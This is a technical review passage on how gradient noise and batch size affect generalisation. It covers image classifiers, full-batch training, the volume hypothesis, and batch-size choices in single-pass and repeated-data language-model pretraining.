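Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that models trained with large batches generalise worse because they are trained for too few steps. Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 78,000 steps with batches of 128, but about 2,400 with batches of 4,096. Hoffer and colleagues found that during the first phase of training, at a high learning rate, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. A run with few steps therefore stays closer to its start and may not reach the wide minima further away.

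They explained the slow growth as a random walk over a rough surface, where barriers get higher with distance and the time to cross one grows exponentially with its height. However, they report later work that found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression, a classifier whose convex loss has no barriers. The growth is therefore weak evidence that networks cross barriers.

Hoffer and colleagues then made three changes to large-batch training, one after another:

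- They raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. For batches of 4,096 instead of 128, this is a factor of 5.7.
- They computed the averages for batch normalisation over small groups of examples within each large batch, a method they call ghost batch normalisation.
- They trained for more epochs, so that both batch sizes took the same number of steps.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Ghost batch normalisation | Equal steps |
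|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

The three changes almost completely closed the gap in all six networks tested. For ResNet-44, almost half of the recovery came from the learning rate alone.

This result shows that a large batch can generalise well, but the training was still noisy. The covariance of the random part of a step is η²Σ/B, so multiplying B by 32 and η by √32 leaves it unchanged. Hoffer and colleagues chose the square-root rule to keep this covariance constant. They got similar accuracy when they kept the learning rate fixed and multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with an average of 1. The noise scale η/B, another measure of the noise, was 5.7 times lower under the square-root rule.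 However, the total random movement over the same number of steps was about the same, so the experiment cannot separate the value of more steps from the value of more random movement.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, examined the role of tuning on a much larger scale. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm, and tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the momentum separately for each batch size. They mainly measured how many steps training took to reach a chosen error on new data. As the batch grew, the number of steps at first fell in inverse proportion to batch size, then fell more slowly, and finally stopped falling.

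No simple rule, including scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, gave the best settings for every problem and batch size. A researcher who tunes at one batch size and extrapolates to another can therefore make the second batch size look worse than it is.

Shallue and colleagues argue that such choices, together with different limits on computing time, explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. A large batch gets fewer steps than a small one if both train for the same number of epochs, but processes more examples if both take the same number of steps. They found no evidence that larger batches necessarily reduce accuracy on new data, though large batches may need extra regularisation. It therefore remains possible that noise acts as a regulariser that large-batch training has to replace.

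### Equal steps and tuned learning rates

Two years later, Smith and colleagues tested whether noise helps even when large-batch training has ample opportunity to fit the training data. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate for each one. They trained 15 networks at each learning rate and averaged the results of the best 12. Ghost batch normalisation always used groups of 64 images, so the randomness it adds did not change with batch size.

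| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Larger batches improved both training loss and test accuracy up to a batch size of 2,048. Above that size, test accuracy fell even though training loss stayed lower than at 2,048, so poor optimisation cannot explain the drop. The extra epochs alone cannot explain it either, because the batch size of 16,384 did no better with fewer steps. Test accuracy also fell for very large batches in several other models, including a language model and networks without batch normalisation.

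This is the best evidence that noise helps at fixed tuning. The question had been hard to settle because the drop began only at batch sizes far above those in common use. At those sizes the noise scale has to fall, because raising the learning rate further to match the batch size would make the steps unstable.

Smith and colleagues also varied the length of training at a fixed batch size of 64. When they increased it from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the learning rate with the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one with the highest test accuracy fell by only a factor of 2. They take this as evidence that generalisation depends on a certain amount of noise early in training. This evidence is less direct than the comparison of batch sizes, because a higher learning rate limits sharpness even without noise.

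The experiments used one type of learning-rate schedule, with learning rates selected on the test set. Selecting them this way is acceptable for a comparison but slightly inflates the absolute accuracies. The other forms of regularisation stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show whether another method could replace the noise.

### Training on the full batch

Geiping and colleagues tried to match the accuracy of SGD while training without gradient noise. Their SGD baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with batches of 128, reached 95.70% accuracy on held-out images. Random sampling was not important to this result. SGD with the same batches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25%, and most of the small drop came from batch normalisation. Fixing the batches removed the randomness between epochs but not the gradient noise, because each batch gradient still differed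 from the full gradient.

They then switched to the full batch and changed the training method step by step. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training method | Steps | Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42% |
| Longer training | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
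| Penalty on groups of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on groups of 32 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run did badly largely because it was undertrained. It took only one step per epoch, and its final training loss was about 300 times that of SGD. Simple random noise was a poor substitute for small batches. Adding it to the gradient lowered accuracy to 61%, and multiplying the gradient by it gave only 79%.

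For the longer run, the learning rate rose to 0.4 over 400 steps and then fell to about 0.1. The loss still jumped occasionally, as it often does when sharpness is near the stability limit. Clipping gradients longer than 0.25 reduced the damage. Clipping shortens the step without changing its direction, so it acts like a lower learning rate wherever the surface is steep.

With gradient clipping, full-batch training fitted the data as well as SGD but was still almost two percentage points less accurate on new images. To close this gap, the researchers added to the loss the penalty on squared batch gradients that theory attributes to SGD. They computed the penalty over fixed groups of training examples and set its strength to the value the theory gives.

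The derivative of this penalty contains the Hessian, which is too large to compute, so the derivative was approximated by moving the weights a tiny distance along a group's gradient and measuring how much that gradient changed. At a learning rate of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy to 94.70% with groups of 128. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8 gave the rest of the improvement, although without the penalty, doubling it slightly reduced accuracy.

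The same settings also worked for three larger networks, which scored about 96%, equal to or slightly better than SGD. A VGG-16 needed a looser clipping limit and came within about half a percentage point of SGD.

#### Removing the randomness of augmentation

These runs still had one random element, data augmentation, which flipped and shifted the images at random and so made the full-batch gradient vary slightly from step to step. Geiping and colleagues also removed this randomness, in one case by training on the original images and in the other by creating ten altered copies of each image before training.

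| Fixed training set | SGD | Full batch with clipping and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 84.32%, or 90.07% after tuning | 89.17% |
| Ten altered copies of each | 95.20% | 95.11% |

The full-batch result on the enlarged dataset comes from a single run. Rounding errors on the graphics processors were far too small to act as hidden noise, and training on the augmented data with fully repeatable arithmetic gave the same accuracy.

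On the original images, the only tuning was to double SGD's learning rate. This raised SGD's accuracy by almost six points, while the final difference between SGD and full-batch training was less than one point. Comparing full-batch training only with untuned SGD would have made it look as if removing noise improved generalisation.

#### What the penalty replaces

One network that generalises without gradient noise is enough to show that noise is not necessary, at least for this kind of problem, but it does not show that noise has no effect. The penalty includes the variance between groups, so the algorithm still moves towards weights where the groups disagree less. In SGD, the noise itself is thought to have this effect.

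Adding the penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), which fits the idea that SGD already has a similar bias. But with a learning rate eight times higher and groups a quarter of the size, the explicit penalty weights the variance between groups 32 times as heavily as the theory implies for the SGD run, ignoring momentum. Training with this kind of penalty can match SGD's accuracy, but that does not show that SGD works in the same way.

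In these experiments, whether gradient noise improves accuracy at fixed settings depends on which settings are used. With settings developed for SGD, full-batch training was 20 points less accurate than SGD. When Geiping and colleagues added clipping and the stronger penalty to SGD, its accuracy fell to 84.35% in a single run, 11 points below full-batch training with the same additions.

Longer training and clipping recovered 18 of the 20 missing points without any attempt to imitate noise. The remaining two points are a rough estimate of what noise, or a substitute for it, adds here. A network that classifies 94% of new images correctly without either must generalise mostly for some other reason. Full-batch training needed ten times as many passes through the data, and each experiment took 16 to 32 hours of processor time, so SGD remains the practical choice.

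### Random guessing as a training method

If noise is not the main reason that networks generalise, the reason could be gradient descent itself or the design of the network. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave an early argument for the design. It compared 13 ways of training a small VGG network, two of which did not use gradients, and all 13 produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model.

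In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues took this argument further by removing gradients altogether. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They found that with very few training examples, this method reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

Guess and check returns each kind of fitting network in proportion to how often random weights produce it. If the result usually generalises, then among all weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well must fill a larger volume than those that do not. The claim that this volume is much larger is called the *volume hypothesis*. If it is true, almost any method that fits the data should generalise well, with or without noise.

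The method is practical only for tiny datasets. If each random network assigned one of two labels to each example at random, with equal probability, finding a network that fit 16 examples would take about 65,000 guesses on average, and 32 examples would take about four billion.

#### A problem with the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 examples. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3%.

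A network with large weights produces large outputs, so its loss is close to zero as soon as it classifies all its training examples correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes and SGD stops improving the network, even though the boundary between the two classes can still lie very close to some examples. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change which class the network predicts.

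Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training example, but further training almost always made them more accurate on new digits. In this setting, good networks occupy only a small part of the volume, but SGD still finds them.

Peleg and Hein next changed the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but hardly better under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and no better or worse under SGD, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width improves guess and check too, but they grouped networks by loss divided by the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein grouped the same kind of networks by a loss adjusted for how steeply the output changes with the input, the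 effect of width reversed. They therefore based their conclusions on plain average accuracy.

SGD outperforms random guessing in these experiments, but gradient noise may not be the reason. SGD also follows the gradient, and comparing it with random guessing doesn't separate the two effects.

### Width and depth in a simpler model

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the same question mathematically. Their model multiplies several weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them, to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning a few patterns determine all its entries.

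They proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. If the unknown matrix is 5 × 5 and there are 15 measurements, networks that match the measurements can still take almost any values in the ten unmeasured directions. The theorem requires the network to be linear or to use a nonlinear function that is symmetric about zero. For Gaussian weights, the advantage over a random draw shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width.

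Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small random weights recovers the matrix in a two-layer version without nonlinear functions. Together, the two results give the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises and guess and check does not. These proofs use full-batch gradient descent, so gradient noise contributes nothing to its success.

Depth has the opposite effect in this model. As more random matrices are multiplied together, the strongest component of the product grows much faster than the others, so the product gets closer to rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, most of the deep networks that fit the measurements nearly recover the whole matrix. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d here is the number of layers.

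This need not conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth harms guess and check, because the theorem assumes a target of exactly the kind that deep products favour, and small sets of digits or photographs do not meet that assumption. The width result fixes how closely a network must fit the measurements before widening the layers, so it does not rule out that guess and check would generalise if the required fit were much closer.

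### More data narrows the gap

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) reported results that favour the volume hypothesis. It used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how common different levels of generalisation are among networks with low training loss. In many of the models, the most common level was at least as good as that reached by carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

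Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that these experiments used much more data than Peleg and Hein, who had at most 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from the ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guess and check would take too long on such problems, so they used a method that counts networks without relying on blind draws.

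They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 so that the networks could be counted. Their algorithm moves between possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and records each network's training and test accuracy. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each pair of accuracies, and is more likely to move to pairs that seem rare. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimate is close to the true count. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

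The number of networks with perfect training accuracy peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network picked at random from among them would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that peak. The table compares this peak with average results from training for the smallest of the three networks.

| Data and number of examples | Random fit | Full-batch descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
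| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Training beat a random fit by 17 to 30 points across all the networks with 30 examples, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that network design matters more as data increase.

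A counting argument, which they trace to two papers from 2024, explains why this could happen. Suppose one random network in a million is right on every input. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting 30 random examples, so nearly all the networks that fit could be bad. With 200 examples, that chance falls below one in a billion, and networks with at least that error rate make up less than 0.1% of those that fit. So if a network's design makes the right function fairly common among random networks, enough data will rule out most of the wrong ones without help from the training method.

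The measurements support this reconciliation only in part. Between 300 and 600 examples, 4 of the 12 differences grew instead of shrinking. Differences in percentage points can also shrink simply because all the methods make fewer errors with more data. On MNIST, a random fit of the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. It is also unclear whether networks with ordinary weights and far larger datasets follow the same trend.

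The same experiment separates the effect of following the gradient from the effect of noise. Full-batch descent had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though both used Adam with the same learning rate, and better tuning might have helped SGD. Full-batch descent, which has no gradient noise, still had a large advantage over random fits on these small datasets. If the training method is a main cause of generalisation there, gradient noise does not explain its effect.

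## Single-pass and repeated-data training of language models

Language models usually go through their training data once, whereas the image networks in the previous section went through theirs many times. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and until recently there was more text than developers had the computing power to train on.

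### Fresh examples at every step

Because single-pass training never reuses an example, there is no fixed training set to overfit, and the loss that training reduces is the loss on new data. If L is that loss, one step of SGD changes it on average by about

−η|∇L|² + (η²/2) ∇LᵀH∇L + (η²/2B) tr(HΣ)

The last term is the increase in loss that the noise causes directly. In training with many epochs, noise can raise the training loss and still lower the test loss. In single-pass training the two losses are the same, so noise can help only if it leads the parameters to a better region. In the single-pass theory of weak signals, noise had no such benefit and only slowed the search.

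### The golden path hypothesis

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether gradient noise changes the path that training takes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text. They also trained an image network on ImageNet for ten epochs with data augmentation to imitate single-pass training.

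On small fixed datasets, runs with large batches were ahead at first, but runs with small batches eventually reached lower test loss. With fresh data, larger batches stayed ahead throughout. These runs were compared at equal numbers of steps, so a run with batches of 512 used eight times as much text as one with batches of 64. When Vyas and colleagues compared the image networks at equal numbers of examples, larger batches did worse.

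Two explanations could account for the better performance of large batches. Noise might send training to a different and worse region, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Alternatively, under their *golden path hypothesis*, noisy runs follow roughly the same path as noise-free gradient descent, with some extra loss from the noise.

To separate the two, they trained the language model with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then switched to 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted to the right. The noise from the smaller batches had therefore set the run back by some steps but had not put it on a different path. Switching from 512 to 64 made the loss jump and then follow a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

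Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, predictions of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.2 apart. Soon after the switch to large batches, the distance between a model and a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random starts. Without the switch, the distance was larger.

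Different random starting weights already lead to quite different predictions, so this test could miss a small effect of noise. Vyas and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the image experiment with identical starting weights, and the result held.

They name several limits. The hypothesis fails on some constructed losses, including the one-dimensional example in which SGD always leaves one of two minima. It does not cover the weights, which can differ a great deal between networks that compute similar functions. The evidence comes from three datasets. They also found that a little weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training, so some regularisation can help even without overfitting. Even the large batches had some noise, so the noise-free path is an extrapolation.

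Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, found the same behaviour in language models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. After a switch to larger batches, the loss quickly joined the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout, in this case without a lasting delay. In their model of single-pass linear regression, the loss at time t is roughly

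t⁻ˢ + ησ² ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)) / b(τ) dτ

Here b(τ) is the batch size at time τ, σ² is the variance of the label noise, s is lower for harder tasks, and β describes how quickly the curvatures fall off. The first term reflects the progress noise-free training would make, and the batch size does not affect it. The second adds up past noise, with less weight on older noise. With β = 2, the extra loss from an earlier small-batch phase falls to a tenth after about 100 units of time. With s = 0.3, halving the first term takes ten times as long as the whole run so far. In this model, noise therefore raises the loss only temporarily, but lost steps are hard to make up.

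### Why a small batch can be cheaper

A small batch can save computation without any regularising effect. In the formula for one step of SGD, the best learning rate lowers the loss by

Δ / (1 + Bₙ/B), with Bₙ = tr(HΣ) / (∇LᵀH∇L)

where Δ is the best possible improvement without noise. Bₙ compares the noise with the gradient, and Sam McCandlish and co-authors introduced it in 2018. (Its simplified form, tr Σ/|∇L|², goes by the name "gradient noise scale", but it is a different quantity from the noise scale η/B.) If Bₙ stays constant, the cost of reaching a given loss is as follows.

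| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bₙ/100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| Bₙ/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Bₙ | 2 | 2 |
| 10 Bₙ | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 Bₙ | 1.01 | 101 |

Computation is roughly proportional to the number of examples processed, so small batches use the least, although they need many more sequential steps. Above Bₙ, a larger batch mostly adds precision to a gradient estimate that was already good enough.

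Bₙ grows as training nears a minimum. In the four-target example, the variance is always 3.5 and the curvature is 1. Bₙ therefore rises from 0.39 at θ = 0, where the gradient is −3, to 350 at θ = 2.9, where the gradient is −0.1.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, tuning the settings of four training algorithms at each batch size. All four did best with the smallest batches, and the differences between the algorithms grew with batch size. Marek and colleagues suggest that language models stay far from convergence, because developers with more computing power usually get a better result from a larger model than from longer training.

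Earlier experiments had found that very small batches work badly. Marek and colleagues trace this to a setting of Adam called β₂. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, and β₂ is the share of the old estimate that survives each step. At β₂ = 0.95, half the estimate comes from the last 13 or 14 steps. That is about 7,000 sequences with batches of 512, but only 13 or 14 sequences with batches of one, far too few for a stable estimate. To keep the same memory in tokens when the batch changes from B to B*, they set

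β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

which gives 0.9999 for a batch of one. With this rule, small batches matched large ones in a replication of one of the earlier experiments.

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with a batch size of one and no momentum matched a standard run of AdamW (Adam with a separate form of weight decay) with a batch size of 512. Adam with a batch size of one did better than both. However, the AdamW run used published settings without further tuning. In a 124-million-parameter model where every learning rate was tuned, Adam with a batch size of one only equalled AdamW, and SGD was slightly worse.

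*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam outperformed SGD even with a batch size of one when training a language model on the human genome, although SGD generally does better relative to Adam as batches shrink. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that larger batches worsen the problems that limit SGD's performance.

These results fit the golden path hypothesis. Large batches do better over the same number of steps because they use more data, while small batches can do better on the same number of tokens because they take more steps. Neither result requires noise to improve the solution. Training on fewer tokens does not necessarily take less time, because small batches can give processors too little work per step and leave them partly idle. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware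 fully busy, which on a large cluster can still be many millions of tokens.

### How current training sets the batch

Developers want large batches because many processors can share the work of each step. The *critical batch size* is the largest batch that reaches about the same loss as smaller ones from the same number of tokens, with the learning rate adjusted for batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), for example, the best loss differed by only 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and a million tokens, so the amount of gradient noise hardly matters at these sizes.

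Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this limit directly. They continued training saved copies of the OLMo language models for two billion tokens each at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in models with one and seven billion parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the amount of training data matters much more than the size of the model.

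The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. It assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and language-model training meets neither condition.

Since the limit rises, Merrill and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubled the batch size twice during the run. This took 43% fewer steps than a run with batches of 1,024 throughout and ended with a loss of 2.543 instead of 2.549. The difference in loss is about as small as the variation between random seeds in similar experiments.

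*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied schedules that hold the learning rate constant for most of training. Small batches needed fewer tokens than large ones to reach a high loss but more to reach a low one. This contradicts the table above, probably because the experiments used the same learning rate for every batch size. At a fixed learning rate, gradient noise keeps the loss above a floor that is higher for smaller batches. Raising the batch size in stages from two to six million tokens gave a lower training loss than keeping it at four million.

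In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) propose another reason to increase the batch size. They moved the weights of untrained models in random directions and found that the variance of the gradient noise grew with the distance moved. Their scheduler increases the batch size as the weights move away from their starting point, to keep the noise from exceeding its initial level. The table gives validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) at equal numbers of tokens.

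| Model | Small batch | Large batch | Adaptive batch | Steps, relative to small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 | 8.8% |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 | 8.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 | 5.3% |

The adaptive runs did best at every model size, but this does not confirm the explanation, because training does not move the weights in random directions and a shrinking gradient would also favour larger batches late in training. The small batch did worst in the two larger models, unlike in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

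Wang and colleagues recommend switching from small to large batches late in training. In their theory, hard tasks need as many steps as possible, so most of the data should go into small batches, with large batches used only at the end to remove the accumulated noise. In one language-model experiment, the best time to switch was after about 70% of the tokens.

### Repeating the same text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect developers to train for several epochs on the same data. Models could then overfit again, and gradient noise may again be useful as a regulariser.

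Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, looked for the best batch size for repeated-data training. Min trained three models repeatedly on one billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and measured the loss on 100 million other tokens.

| Model | Validation loss, batch of 512 | Validation loss, batch of 64 | Best number of passes, batch of 64 |
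|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.124 | 2.977 | 20 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 | 32 |
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 | 112 |

For the largest model, the smaller batch raised the typical probability of the correct next token by about 16%. With batches of 512, that model was hardly better than a model a third of its size. The loss was also higher with batches smaller than 64, so it forms a U-shaped curve. When Min repeated the largest model's runs on two other samples of a billion tokens, 64 was still the best batch size, and the loss at each batch size varied by at most a few thousandths. Two published rules for single-pass training give recommended batch sizes about three and five times larger for the same amount of computation.

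#### Under-training does not explain the gap

One pass over the data takes about 480 steps with batches of 512, compared with 3,800 with batches of 64. Early in training, the large-batch run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lagged behind because it had taken fewer steps. Later, it overfitted, as its training loss fell below that of the small-batch run while its validation loss stayed higher and eventually rose.

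Batches of 16 had a similar problem. Late in training, they gave lower training loss than batches of 64 but higher validation loss, which Min attributes to the many extra steps. A smaller batch therefore does not always mean stronger regularisation. Keeping β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size may also have contributed. If 0.95 suits batches of 512, the rule of Marek and colleagues would raise β₂ to about 0.998 for batches of 16.

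#### Why noise is only the likely cause

Min writes that noise from small batches "likely" acts as a regulariser. The batch size also changes the number of steps and the best learning rate, and no experiment in the study varied the noise alone.

These effects are hard to separate. All the runs used AdamW, so the ratio η/B, derived for plain SGD, does not measure their noise. The usual rule for Adam is to keep the noise constant by scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The largest model used a learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 64 and 0.002 with batches of 256, which should give equal noise under this rule. Yet the validation loss was 2.977 with the smaller batch and 3.037 with the larger one. Either the rule is inaccurate here or something besides noise strength matters, such as the number of steps.

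Other evidence favours regularisation. Min varied how the text was presented in each pass, then also shared one set of weights between the model's input and output layers and applied weight decay to those weights. These results are for the largest model.

| Training method | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in the same order | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences in new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
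| Documents joined into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| New sequences, shared weights and weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

Each change helped the large batch more than the small one, as one would expect if the large batch had lacked regularisation. With all the changes, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128. The best batch size was also larger for larger collections of text, which are harder to overfit.

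Weight decay follows a similar pattern. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that strong weight decay raises the loss in a single pass but lowers it when data repeat and there is enough computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion parameters that made eight passes needed a weight decay of 3.2, whereas 0.1 is common. In Min's runs with batches of 64, the best value stayed at 0.3 from the first pass to the last, perhaps because the small batch already provided enough regularisation.

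#### Attempts to restore the noise

If gradient noise causes the benefit of small batches, adding noise to large batches should recover it. Min tried adding structured noise to the gradients, but the gradients kept spiking and training never stabilised. This failure is little evidence for or against the hypothesis, because a test needs a run that trains properly. Neither reducing the batch size during training nor merging several separately trained copies of a model improved the trade-off between time and loss.

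The most promising attempt was DiLoCo, in which several workers each take 32 steps on small batches before combining their results. It improved accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by about two to three percentage points. Its effect on validation loss was inconsistent. Compared with the best ordinary run of the same number of steps, its loss was lower in the shortest comparison (3.217 versus 3.221) but higher in the longest (3.128 versus 3.091).

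Randomness in the data has worked better than randomness added to the gradient. Min's reshuffled documents are one example. Xu and colleagues instead added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the input hidden at random. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

#### The cost in time

Small batches need many sequential steps, and extra processors can shorten each step only by a limited amount. With a deadline of 8,000 steps, Min's largest model did best with a larger batch spread over 64 processors, but with 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 processors reached a lower loss.

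Min also extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of unique text, and estimated 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, which would take about 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. Min calls this figure illustrative because the experiments covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and three billion tokens.
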